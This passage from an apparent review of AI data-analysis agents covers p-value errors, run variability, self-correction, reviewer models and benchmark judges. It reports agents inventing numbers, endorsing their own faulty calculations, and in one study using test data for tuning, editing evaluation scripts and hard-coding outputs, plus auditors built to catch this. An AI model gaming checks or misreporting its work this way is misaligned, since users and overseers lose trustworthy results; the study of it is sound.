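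Human baselines are also becoming harder to obtain, because analysts now use AI. In the October 2025 competition described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), the 29 teams could use any AI tools, so their results measure people and AI working together.

### Significance as all or nothing

Researchers often treat p = 0.049 as proof of an effect and p = 0.051 as proof of no effect, although the evidence is nearly identical. McShane and colleagues tested whether language models do the same, using questions from earlier studies in which applied researchers and, to a somewhat lesser extent, statisticians had done so.

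In one question, 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B, and the model had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover with A. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is about 1 − p/2, or 97.55% for p = 0.049 and 97.45% for p = 0.051. McShane and colleagues therefore count "more likely with A" as correct for every p-value they used. A cautious reader could defend answering "cannot be determined", but not switching answers at p = 0.05.

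Most of the 12 models made this switch, including o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, and every version of ChatGPT. Adding the American Statistical Association's advice against relying on a threshold did not help and may have made the problem worse, possibly because it drew more attention to p-values.

Another question asked only which of two averages was higher, which required no inference. Patients in group A lived for 8.2 months on average and patients in group B for 7.5. Most models did well when the answer options began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part". Without those words, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the averages were no different in 1,566 of 3,000 trials. The extra words had made little difference to human researchers, so the models' errors resemble human ones but do not have exactly the same triggers.

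These models all date from January 2025 or earlier, and the prompts asked for only an answer letter, so most of the models could not reason before answering. Newer agents may do better, but SDABench found that 2026 models still misjudged statistical significance in some inferential tasks.

### Shared errors and errors more common in agents

People and agents both leak test data, run unplanned specifications, misread p-values, and make consequential choices in data preparation without reporting them. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, cite research that traces many differences among economists to decisions about data preparation and analysis, many of which a published article would probably not mention. None of these studies shows which group makes such errors more often under equal conditions. Agents may have learned some of these errors from human work, as McShane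 and colleagues suggest for p-values.

Agents probably invent results more often than human analysts do. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw some agents submit confident reports with entirely made-up numbers, and others repeat the published result of the red-card study instead of analysing the data. On IDA-Bench, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 similarly made up numbers. People also fabricate results, but an honest analyst is unlikely to write a full report on a regression they never ran. The comparison is still informal, because no study has counted invented results among people and agents on the same task.

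### Whether repeated runs fail together

A user can easily rerun an agent, so they could analyse the data several times and trust the most common answer. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of making a particular error. If five runs are independent, the chance that at least three make it is about 6%. If the runs either all make the error or all avoid it, the chance stays at 20%.

To measure how much repeated runs differ, Cui and Alexander asked six models to write code for an analysis of 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The code had to combine 12 yearly files, mark reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each organisation and year, and regress this rate on the number of appointments. They ran each model ten times with each combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, and 408 of the 480 attempts produced a regression. Temperature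 controls how often a model picks less likely words, and at zero the model should almost always pick the most likely one.

Identical prompts gave different results even at temperature zero. The estimates fell into clusters, mainly because the scripts prepared the data in a few different ways. They differed in whether they included every file, how they read the years, how they sorted tied records, and whether they kept records with no organisation. Most runs matched the human analyst's finding of no significant relationship, but a few produced a significant one. The models wrote their code without seeing any output, so an agent that could inspect its results might vary less.

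Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times and examining the distribution of results. This would reveal unstable choices but could miss an error that the runs share. When a model's reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were almost always lower, so averaging more runs would not have removed the difference. One possible reason is that the models replaced the official reappointment markers with their own, which would miss people whose first appointment came before the data began in 2013. The human analysis is only one reading of the instructions, so the lower rates are not necessarily wrong.

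Other studies give clearer examples of shared errors, such as the six eye-clinic runs that all excluded the same 184 eyes. How alike the runs are depends on the agent. Alizadeh and colleagues compared pairs of specifications by dividing the number of choices found in both by the number found in at least one. The median was 0.70 for pairs from Codex and 0.45 for pairs from Claude Code, the same as for pairs from human analysts. Repeating an analysis with Codex would therefore probably explore fewer alternatives than giving it to several human teams.

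Two models can also agree because they share a starting point. Zeng and colleagues gave one model's written workflow to a second model, GPT-4o, which wrote new code from it. When o3-mini was the first model and revision was allowed, the two reached the same result on 71.5% of the DiscoveryBench questions. Since no model in the study was right on more than 35.6%, they must have agreed on wrong answers to at least 35.9% of the questions. Results that the second model reproduced were still more likely to be correct than those it didn't.

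Cui and Alexander also suggest using models from at least two companies. This should help when the models tend to make different choices, but Claude Code's and Codex's specifications were more similar to each other (0.55) than to the human teams' (0.38 and 0.45). In the CausalVerify trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong number.

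## Whether agents find their own mistakes

Rerunning an analysis cannot expose an error that every run shares, but an agent might still find it by checking its own work. Studies of "self-correction" often combine four separate abilities. The table illustrates them with the join that duplicated a patient and raised the mean cost from 200 to 225.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Noticing a fault unprompted | During the analysis, the agent sees that three patients have become four rows. |
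| Finding it on request | A user asks for a check, and the agent reports that a patient appears twice. |
| Locating the cause | The agent traces the wrong mean to the join, not to the later calculation. |
| Repairing it without adding another | The agent keeps one row per patient. If it deleted rows with repeated costs instead, it could also remove a different patient with the same cost. |

### Feedback after a crash and after a silent error

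When a Python script crashes, the traceback gives the type of error and the line where execution stopped. The agent knows that something is wrong, has a good clue to the cause, and can test a repair by rerunning the script. After a silent error, the agent gets the same kind of output as after a correct analysis, and a successful rerun doesn't show that the error is fixed, because the faulty version also runs.

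Regular checks by a language model miss many silent errors. DS-STAR's verifier runs in every round, yet the silent errors that Yan and colleagues counted affected 38% of its 1,054 tasks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that no language model reviewing its own output would notice a join that had paired every row of one table with every row of the other, although a simple rule about row counts would catch it. This claim is too strong, since an agent could print the row count itself, and the paper offers no measurement to support it.

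Agents do better when their mistakes are visible. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, typically within two or three steps. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. If an agent clicks on the wrong field, the next screenshot usually shows it. A wrong join produces a wrong number, but the agent has no expected value to compare it with, so the recovery rate for silent errors in data analysis is probably lower.

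An agent can fix a visible fault without reconsidering its method. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether better blades pass inspection more often. When its first script printed no answer, the agent rewrote the code but kept a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.006 instead of the expected 0.012. The system's inspector checked only that the code ran. The paper calls the one-sided answer statistically defensible, so this may not be an error, but the inspector would also have passed an invalid test.

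### Noticing a failed check and carrying on

An agent can also calculate a statistic that shows a problem and then ignore it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 simulated quality-control projects, in which engineering standards determine whether the next analysis is valid. For example, the agent has to check a measuring instrument before it analyses the measurements. The instrument passes only if it accounts for at most 30% of the variation in the study and can distinguish at least five categories. At 40 decision points, the next analysis is valid for some versions of the data and invalid for others.

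Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Agents correctly calculated and reported the failing diagnostic in 272 of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course, but in 201 of those 272 (74%) they still ran the analysis that the diagnostic ruled out.

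This score is strict, because it counts a forbidden calculation even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts also read a sample of reports from 11 of the models. They estimated that, of the reports that should have stopped or changed course, 47% acted on invalid evidence (95% interval 31% to 61%). An agent can also calculate a failing value without recognising that it fails. When Peng and colleagues added the rules about prerequisites to the prompt in a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on these decisions rose by 25 percentage points, to 44%. The model had probably not learned some of the rules or had failed to recall them.

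GPT-6 Astra responded more to permission to stop. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it was told in the prompt that a justified stop counted as completing the task. But its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%, so some of the gain came from stopping more often in general.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) lists the same problem among the recurring failures of research agents, which can identify a flaw and still report the original conclusion. Similarly, the eye-clinic agent called a reversed effect paradoxical and presented it as a finding.

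### Planted pitfalls in machine-learning code

Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Pitfalls*, tested whether models find common errors when asked to review a script. They prepared 20 short Python scripts, each with one known error. Google's Gemini wrote the scripts and a human expert checked them. Gemini usually made the required error without being told to, and the researchers inserted it in some of the other scripts.

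Four other models then had to list the issues in each script. The three open models answered 25 times per script, and GitHub Copilot, which used GPT-4, answered five times. The table shows recall, here the percentage of answers that identified the planted pitfall.

| Pitfall | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Code Llama 34B | CodeQwen1.5 7B | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models scored on the same test set | 84 | 84 | 88 | 100 |
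| Shuffled time series | 44 | 24 | 8 | 100 |
| Scaling before the split | 12 | 12 | 0 | 100 |
| Filling gaps before the split | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing features before the split | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The same person on both sides of the split | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 pitfalls | 37 | 35 | 30 | 50 |

Recall did not depend on how much harm a pitfall does. Copilot always found early scaling, which left AUROC unchanged in the tests by Sharma and Roth, but never found early feature selection, which raised it by about 0.02. The script that had the same people in both the training and test sets used medical data with a patient identifier column. Models often commented on that column, but only to recommend removing it from the predictors, which would leave the same patients in both sets.

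Copilot's scores of 0% and 100% come from five answers about a single script, so they may not hold for other scripts with the same pitfall. Kumar and colleagues also did not count false alarms, and a model that listed all 20 pitfalls for every script would have had perfect recall. They argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm. This is reasonable when a student reads the feedback, but an agent that acts on a false alarm may damage correct code.

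All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Later tests use newer models but different scripts, so they do not show how much recall has improved. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports on five models that audited bioinformatics tasks and their reference programs. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, exactly identified 13 of 24 issues that experts had corrected, and the five models together identified 20. One fault in the programs was a filter, not mentioned in the instructions, that silently removed genes.

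### A published paper with leakage

Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a 2021 paper on recognising gestures from a drone. The 2021 paper used data from six people, with 90% of the samples in the training set and 10% in the test set, and reported a test accuracy of 99.09%. It does not mention splitting the data by person, and without such a split the same people would be in both sets. All six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified this problem.

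The study had no leakage-free control, so it cannot measure false alarms. A model that found leakage in every paper would have done just as well. The prompt also asked whether the procedure was free from leakage and told the models to examine the learning curves, so the result does not show whether they would notice leakage unprompted. Varga mentions existing critiques of the paper, which some models may have seen in training.

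The models' explanations are better evidence than their verdicts, because they mentioned the six participants and the missing split by person. Only GLM-5 pointed out that the classifier version had been chosen for its highest test accuracy, which is a second form of leakage. The reviews also contained errors. DeepSeek-V3 added up the samples and got 9,869, while Kimi 2.5 gave the total as 8,869 and GLM-5 as about 9,669.

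Telling a reviewer what to look for can help a lot. *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026) describes a software project in which a written rule had no effect for weeks, until model reviewers checked the code against it and found violations. However, only six of the project's nine recorded defects fell under any written rule.

### False alarms on correct code

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both detection and false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code for single steps of research problems from SciCode, a benchmark with numerical tests written by scientists. The experiment used 81 solutions that failed the tests and 150 that passed. Haiku and GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, reviewed each solution eight times without seeing the tests. A solution counted as flagged if at least one review found a fault serious enough to block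 it.

| Reviewer | Task in the prompt | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Single step | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whole problem | 40.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Single step | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Terra's recall was highest when the prompt contained the whole problem, but it then also flagged most of the correct code, sometimes because one step did not solve the entire problem. Haiku's reviews of its own code gave little information. If one solution in five were faulty, its single-step reviews would flag about 5 faulty and 14 correct solutions in every 100, so a flag would raise the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 26%.

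These results do not show that Haiku is especially bad at finding its own errors, because Terra may be the better reviewer. Haiku also ran at temperature zero, so its eight reviews probably differed less, giving it fewer chances to find something new. Some SciCode tests reject correct solutions, which would make both reviewers look worse than they are.

A reviewer can also detect a problem but rate it as unimportant. On ordinary programming tasks, a stronger model from Haiku's developer recommended blocking only 3.6% of the faulty solutions. Counting all comments, including minor advice, Dong found that the model commented on 59.1% of the faulty solutions, but also on 34.0% of the correct ones.

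### Manuscripts with inserted errors

Many users see the written report but not the code. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as reviewers of 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the manuscripts and left contradictory evidence elsewhere in each so that a careful reader could detect the change. One kind of edit added "p = 0.08" to a claim of a significant improvement. Others changed a number in the abstract, reversed a trend or misdescribed a figure.

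With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. The table shows the detection rates for three types.

| Inserted error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Contradictory number | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Errors in the statistical claims were probably easier to detect because the contradiction is within one sentence, whereas a reader has to compare a reversed trend with a table elsewhere. Telling the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised overall detection to 22.2%. Giving them the figures lowered detection, and half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had not received.

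The models' scores hardly varied with paper quality. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Given only the text, the two models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for all three groups. A user who asks such a model to rate an analysis would learn little from a score of 7.

In the study, Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the manuscripts and judged which reviews had found an error. These overlapping roles may have given it an advantage over Qwen, although its judgments matched human judgments in 92.1% of the 63 cases checked. Alharbi reports no false-alarm rate.

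### Errors with no visible contradiction

The inserted errors contradicted other parts of the manuscript, but a silent error in a real analysis often does not. If an agent drops patients by mistake, its table, abstract and conclusion will all use the same wrong number. *VADE* (2026) compares reading an analysis with redoing it from the same evidence. An inspector who read the analysis found most numerical errors and most cases of missing evidence, but missed 16 of 28 defects in which the analysis was consistent and the evidence also supported another reasonable answer. The comparison is biased towards redoing the work, because it covers only defects that a second, independent analysis had already exposed.

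Redoing an analysis would not reveal that it had been selected from many. In the study of personas with different beliefs, Miao, Pritchard and Zou had an AI reviewer check 160 analyses for major errors. It passed 137 (86%), with no significant difference in pass rates between personas that reached opposite conclusions. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, who did not know that agents had produced the analyses, also approved work from both sides.

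### Reviews by the agent that did the analysis

Few studies directly test how well an agent reviews its own completed analysis. Dong's test of Haiku comes close but covers only single steps of code. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually run a diagnostic once someone had named it, which is easier than working out what to check. The PRVR procedure raised the share of hazards that an agent reported, but it combined a review with better planning and retries. None of these studies measured both detections and false alarms when agents reviewed their own finished analyses, some with a known silent error and some without.

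*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, based on the model MiniMax M3, that miscalculated a study's power, which is the probability that the study detects an effect of a given size. The agent's formula counted a factor of six twice, so it reported a power of 23% when the standard formula gives about 8–14%. In its self-review, the agent called the power analysis the strongest part of the paper and said the weakest was an interpretation that it had already qualified. A user who read this review would have trusted the faulty calculation more. This single case does not show how often agents endorse their own errors.

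*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that, in experiments on mathematics, models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when a user presents it. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, also showed this pattern. Prompting models to continue with a word such as "But" or "However" made them correct more of their own errors, so they had some of the necessary ability but did not use it. On this basis, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model should review its work in a new session, where the analysis looks like someone else's. However, a new session would not supply knowledge the model lacks, such as when a statistical method is valid.

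### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured several of the abilities separately. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For each wrong solution, the model had to say whether the solution was correct and then try to correct it. In another condition, the model first guessed which step was wrong and received that guess as a hint.

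| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Corrected without a hint | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Corrected with the model's own hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it recognised, because solving a problem again can give the right answer without diagnosing the error. Agents in the study by Duan and colleagues similarly recovered from 172 errors without visibly recognising them. Hints lowered the correction rate for GPT-3.5 and Haiku, perhaps because the models had picked the wrong step. DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 with hints, although Li says that hints hurt every model.

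Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have recognised 100% of its errors. The experiment also did not test whether asking a model to check its work makes it spoil correct solutions. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 solutions without a hint, but its accuracy would not have improved if the same request had made it spoil 45 of its 332 correct ones (14%). DeepSeek corrected only 5, so spoiling about 1% of its 470 correct solutions would have cancelled the gain. *Cross-Context Review* cites research in which self-correction sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

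### Whether stronger models make errors that are harder to correct

Li explains DeepSeek's low correction rate with the *error depth hypothesis*, which is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors that are harder for them to correct. Arithmetic slips count as shallow, and misread questions and faulty reasoning count as deep. By the models' own classification, deep errors made up 77% of DeepSeek's errors and 38% of GPT-3.5's.

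The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the difference between its correction rate and GPT-3.5's could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24 in a simple comparison). Haiku does not fit the pattern, because 63% of its errors were deep and it still had the highest correction rate without a hint. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce the effect. If 1% of the 500 reference answers were wrong, five of DeepSeek's 30 errors could be right answers marked wrong, and good reasoning would not change them.

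One part of the hypothesis probably does apply to data analysis. Statistical software does the arithmetic, so most of the remaining errors are deep ones for weak and strong agents alike. For example, none of the Fisher-R1 failures that Miao, Mu and colleagues examined was a miscalculated p-value in an otherwise correct analysis. Solving the problem again may also help less than in school mathematics, because an agent can make the same choice every time, as happened with the cohort boundary in the eye-clinic study.

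The claim about stronger models has less support. On DMAIC-Bench, the 13 models' accuracy on decisions to stop or change course ranged from 10% to 25% and did not clearly decline as overall scores rose from 0.38 to 0.66. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and improved the most when given permission to stop. None of these studies gave weaker and stronger agents the same silent errors to correct, which would test the claim properly.

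## Scoring the method as well as the answer

Agents often miss their own silent errors, so evaluations need an outside check. The simplest one compares the final answer with a key, but it can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a user asks which region has the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts, and the records show:

| Excluding trial accounts | North | South |
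|---|---|---|
| Revenue last quarter | 8,000 | 4,500 |
| Customers with an open account | 40 | 30 |
| Customers who bought something last quarter | 40 | 20 |

The answer key counts everyone with an open account as active. Average revenue is then 200 in the North and 150 in the South, so the expected answer is "North". One agent compares total revenue instead and answers "North". It gets full marks for a method that fails when a region has many customers who each spend little. Another agent counts only customers who bought something, which gives averages of 200 in the North and 225 in the South. It answers "South" and gets no marks, although the user never defined "active" and this definition is reasonable. P-Bench has the same weakness because it scores only the decision and the p-value.

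### Running the code

A program can check each stage of an analysis if every stage has one correct result. Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DAComp*, use such checks for 80 data-engineering tasks. The agent builds or changes a pipeline, a series of database queries in which later queries use the tables that earlier ones produce. A script runs the pipeline, compares its tables with a reference and calculates three scores:

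- The component score tests each query with correct input tables, so an error in one query does not affect the others.
- The cascading score runs the queries in order and gives no credit to a query that depends on a wrong table.
- The success rate counts only pipelines in which every table is right.

If a pipeline has ten equally weighted queries in a chain and only the first is wrong, its component score is 90% and its cascading score is zero. GPT-5, the best of seven models from 2025, had a component score of 62.0% and a cascading score of 30.8% when it built pipelines from scratch. When it had to change an existing pipeline, it got every table right in only 20% of tasks, even with eight attempts at each.

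These checks need no judge, but they compare tables and not code, so a faulty query can still pass.

### Comparing the stated and the executed computation

Dutta and Moharir check the query itself by comparing its operations with those of the reference query. In one condition, the model wrote only a query. In a second, it first summarised the planned operations in words. In the third, it first wrote an execution contract, a structured record of the tables, join key, filters, measure and order of operations. For the revenue question, a contract would specify revenue divided by the number of distinct customers, so a query that only added up revenue would fail.

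The model did not always do what it had stated. With a summary in words, 83 of 100 queries ran, but only 67 responses were consistent from the summary through the query to the answer. With a contract, 82 queries ran and 82 responses were consistent. However, 40 queries passed the full check with a contract, barely more than the 39 that passed with a query alone.

The check also passes queries that return the wrong answer. Of the 39 queries that passed in the query-only condition, only 9 gave the right answer. A query with exactly the same operations as the reference would return the same rows, so the check must miss some differences, perhaps a wrong value in a filter. It can also reject valid rewrites. Dutta and Moharir have not yet had independent reviewers judge the disputed cases, so there is no figure for how often the check agrees with experts.

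They also recommend that an agent commit to its computation before it sees any data values, so that it cannot fit the plan to the result. The experiment did not test this. Zeng and colleagues checked the written method by having a second model rebuild the analysis from it.

### Rubrics with several accepted paths

The other main part of DAComp has 100 open-ended business questions, which an agent can answer in more than one valid way. Scoring takes four steps:

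1. Experts divide each question into smaller requirements, 5.7 on average.
2. For each one, they list the valid approaches, or paths, usually about two. Each path has its own rubric items, some with expected values that the experts calculated in advance.
3. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks the path closest to the agent's work and applies only the items for that path.
4. The rubric score is the number of points earned divided by the number available.

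A rubric for the revenue question could have two paths. The path for customers with an open account would have expected values of 200 and 150, and the path for customers who bought something would have 200 and 225. Both valid answers would pass, and the agent that compared totals would match neither.

Experts cannot foresee every valid method. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled answers from five models and confirmed that the listed paths covered every strategy they saw. The rubrics also include general criteria for sound methods that are not on the list. The best model, GPT-5, had a total score of 50.8 out of 100 and earned 43.8% of the points for accuracy. (The paper's text gives its total as 56.1.)

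To test the judge, experts marked 300 responses against more than 7,000 items. Lei and colleagues measured agreement with a form of *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance have a kappa of 0.8. Kappa was 0.906 between experts and 0.834 between the judge and the experts, so the judge applied the rubrics almost as consistently as the experts did. High agreement does not show that the rubrics cover every serious flaw. If no rubric item covers duplicate customers, the judge and the experts can agree perfectly about a report that counts some customers twice.

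The scores also depend on the judge model. GPT-5's total score ranged from 53.7 to 71.6 across five judges, although the ranking of the seven tested agents hardly changed. DAComp scores are therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how many analyses are valid.

### Model judges of assumptions and model choice

In *StatABench*, Zhu and colleagues used a judge without a list of accepted paths. They took 30 open-ended tasks from modelling competitions, in which an agent must clean the data, choose a model and write a report. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored each report on seven criteria, and the total is the unweighted average of those scores. The table compares two agent systems, both running on DeepSeek-V3.

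| Criterion | MathModelAgent: score | Kappa | LLM-MM-Agent: score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the report | 71.5 | 0.47 | 34.0 | 0.54 |
| Rigour of the modelling | 52.5 | 0.70 | 59.0 | 0.65 |
| Use of real data | 56.5 | 0.58 | 39.5 | 0.69 |
| Depth of analysis | 70.0 | 0.54 | 59.0 | 0.32 |
| Innovation | 14.5 | 0.23 | 65.5 | 0.36 |
| Practicality and scientific validity | 91.0 | 0.09 | 69.0 | 0.52 |
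| Treatment of bias | 77.0 | 0.28 | 54.0 | 0.49 |
| Average | 61.9 | 0.41 | 54.3 | 0.51 |

Agreement was highest for modelling and use of data, the two criteria closest to the choice of method. It was lowest for MathModelAgent's practicality and scientific validity, even though the average scores were close, at 91 from the judge and 87 from people. Averages can match while raters disagree about individual reports. Kappa can also be low when almost every report gets a similar high score, because chance agreement is then high. This version of kappa pools the judge with the human raters, so some of the disagreement may be between people. A score of 91 for scientific validity is weak evidence that the analyses were valid, although the low kappa does not prove that the judge was wrong.

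Average kappa fell to 0.25 with GPT-5 as the judge and to 0.19 with Grok-4. Zhu and colleagues chose Gemini because it agreed best with people. They used the same figures to choose Gemini and to report its agreement for LLM-MM-Agent, so agreement might be slightly lower on new ratings.

StatABench also has 404 questions with fixed answers. GPT-5.1, the best model, got 68.6% of them right. On the 198 practical questions among them, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 53.5% to 85.4% when it ran in a different agent framework, so a score describes the whole system and not only the language model.

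### A reviewer that runs its own checks

A judge that reads a finished report cannot see an error that left no sign in it. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to sort recordings into 12 voice commands. A wrong file path made every test recording load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 of them "unknown". The submission was valid and the trace showed no error. A reviewer agent found that the predicted probabilities were identical for every recording, traced this to the file path and identified the fix.

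The system, AdaPRA, reviews the work while it is still in progress:

1. The working agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next, makes five attempts at a Kaggle competition and keeps its files between attempts.
2. Every 10 turns, or 20 on hard tasks, and whenever the agent tries to finish, the reviewer agent reads the trace and files. The reviewer is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and it cannot change the agent's work.
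3. The reviewer starts with 19 rubric items, such as whether cross-validation is free of leakage. For each item, it can write and run its own test. It might recalculate a validation score from the saved predictions, for example.
4. It estimates how important each item is at this stage and how likely it is that the work meets it. The agent receives only the important items that it has probably failed, with suggested fixes.
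5. The reviewer can add an item for the task at hand, but only after running a check for it.

A model compiled 17 of the 19 items by comparing strong and weak attempts at the same task in earlier runs. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile of the best of five attempts.

| System | 38 easy tasks | 54 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original system, files deleted after each attempt | 44.5 | 21.3 |
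| Files kept, no reviewer | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Reviewer that cannot run code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| Reviewer with fixed rubric items | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| Full AdaPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |

Of the 24.5-point gain on easy tasks, 16.3 points come from the new working environment and 8.2 from the reviewer. On hard tasks, the reviewer adds 10.6 points. Letting the reviewer run code accounts for 6.0 points on easy tasks (p = 0.012) and 4.3 on hard ones, where the difference could be chance (p = 0.077). These figures are somewhat flattering, because Naik and colleagues identified the best attempt using leaderboard scores that the agent never saw. Averaged over all attempts, the reviewer's gain was 9.7 points on easy tasks and 5.9 on hard ones.

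A higher percentile does not always mean a more valid method. Much of the gain may come from Sonnet's advice on building better models, since the most common failures were trying too few kinds of models and repeating nearly identical experiments. In the runs with fixed rubric items, though, the reviewer flagged invalid cross-validation at least once in 57% of attempts at hard tasks. AdaPRA has been tested only on prediction competitions, not on questions about causes or effects. The reviewer accounts for 75% of the cost of a run on the hard tasks.

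### Keeping the agent away from the test set

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, removed opportunities for some errors instead of relying only on a judge. In a pilot, they gave agents 12 scientific prediction tasks with the original papers, code and data, and asked them to improve the published scores. In five tasks, the agents took at least one serious shortcut:

- They reported results only for a favourable part of the test set.
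- They used test data to choose models or settings.
- They changed the evaluation script, or claimed that the official measure was wrong and used another.
- They wrote final outputs directly into the code or copied earlier predictions.

Zhong and colleagues note that such behaviour need not be malicious, because many of the original code collections had no clear measure or fixed data split. For the main study, Agent4Sci, they therefore reproduced each published result, fixed the splits and separated the work into three stages. The working agent can access only training and validation data. A separate agent runs the submitted model on the hidden test set. An auditing agent then inspects the trace and files for the shortcuts seen in the pilot and for other misconduct.

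At least one of four agents improved on the published result in each of the 20 benchmarks, and the auditor flagged no runs. Zhong and colleagues had three other agents audit half of the runs again, and they reached the same verdicts. In the pilot, auditors from three model families also flagged every known case of cheating, and people agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs.

The hidden test set is the stronger safeguard because an agent that tunes too closely to the validation data will usually lower its own test score, whether or not an auditor notices. The clean audits are weaker evidence. The known cases from the pilot were severe, so it is unclear whether the auditors would notice a subtler fault, such as an undisclosed change to the training data.

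### How often judges are wrong

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks in which an agent carries out a whole research project. A model judge marks the result against a list of yes-or-no items. In a spot check of 50 items from the development tasks, the judge was right on 46 (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 98%).

This sample shows that the judge is usually right about single items of this kind, but it is too small to show how often the judge misses a serious flaw. If the agent had failed 15 of the 50 items and all of the judge's four errors were undeserved passes, the judge would have caught only 11 of the 15 failures, or 73%.

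Even a judge with high accuracy on single items will mark at least one item wrong in many reports. The 40 test tasks have 12.7 scored items on average, according to *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026). If errors are independent, the judge, with 92% accuracy per item, would mark all 13 items of a typical report correctly only 34% of the time (0.92¹³). At the ends of the confidence interval for its accuracy, this figure would be 6% or 75%.

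A larger test gave similar accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used 2,458 rubric checks labelled by people, 843 of them on coding agents. On measures where random guessing scores 50, Kimi K2.6 scored 90 to 95 and GPT-5.4 scored 86 to 93. These checks covered coding and online research, so judges may do worse on statistical assumptions.

In the AstaBench spot check, the judge's mistakes included passing steps that the agent had mentioned only vaguely. A judge can reward confident prose in this way. For example, some rubric items cover whether the agent performed significance testing, and a report that calls an improvement "statistically significant" may earn the point even if the agent ran no test. Giving the judge the code and logs should help it catch invented steps, as it did in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. But even a perfect judge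 would give the point to an agent that ran a test and treated repeated readings from one person as readings from different people, because the item covers only whether a test was run.

Better rubric items may matter more than a better judge. In *RubricBench* (2026), which tests judges on general tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance, when it used one method of generating its own rubrics. With rubrics written by people, it was right 84.9% of the time. The prompting methods also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

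### One total or separate verdicts

A weighted total can rank an invalid analysis above a sound one. Suppose a rubric has 13 equally weighted items and an analysis passes all of them except the one on data leakage. It scores 12/13, or 92%, although its main result is invalid. A sound analysis that lacks a chart, an error analysis and documentation scores 10/13, or 77%. The sound analysis would rank higher only if the leakage item had more than three times the weight of each other item. The leakage item would need even more weight if the sound analysis lacked several more minor items.

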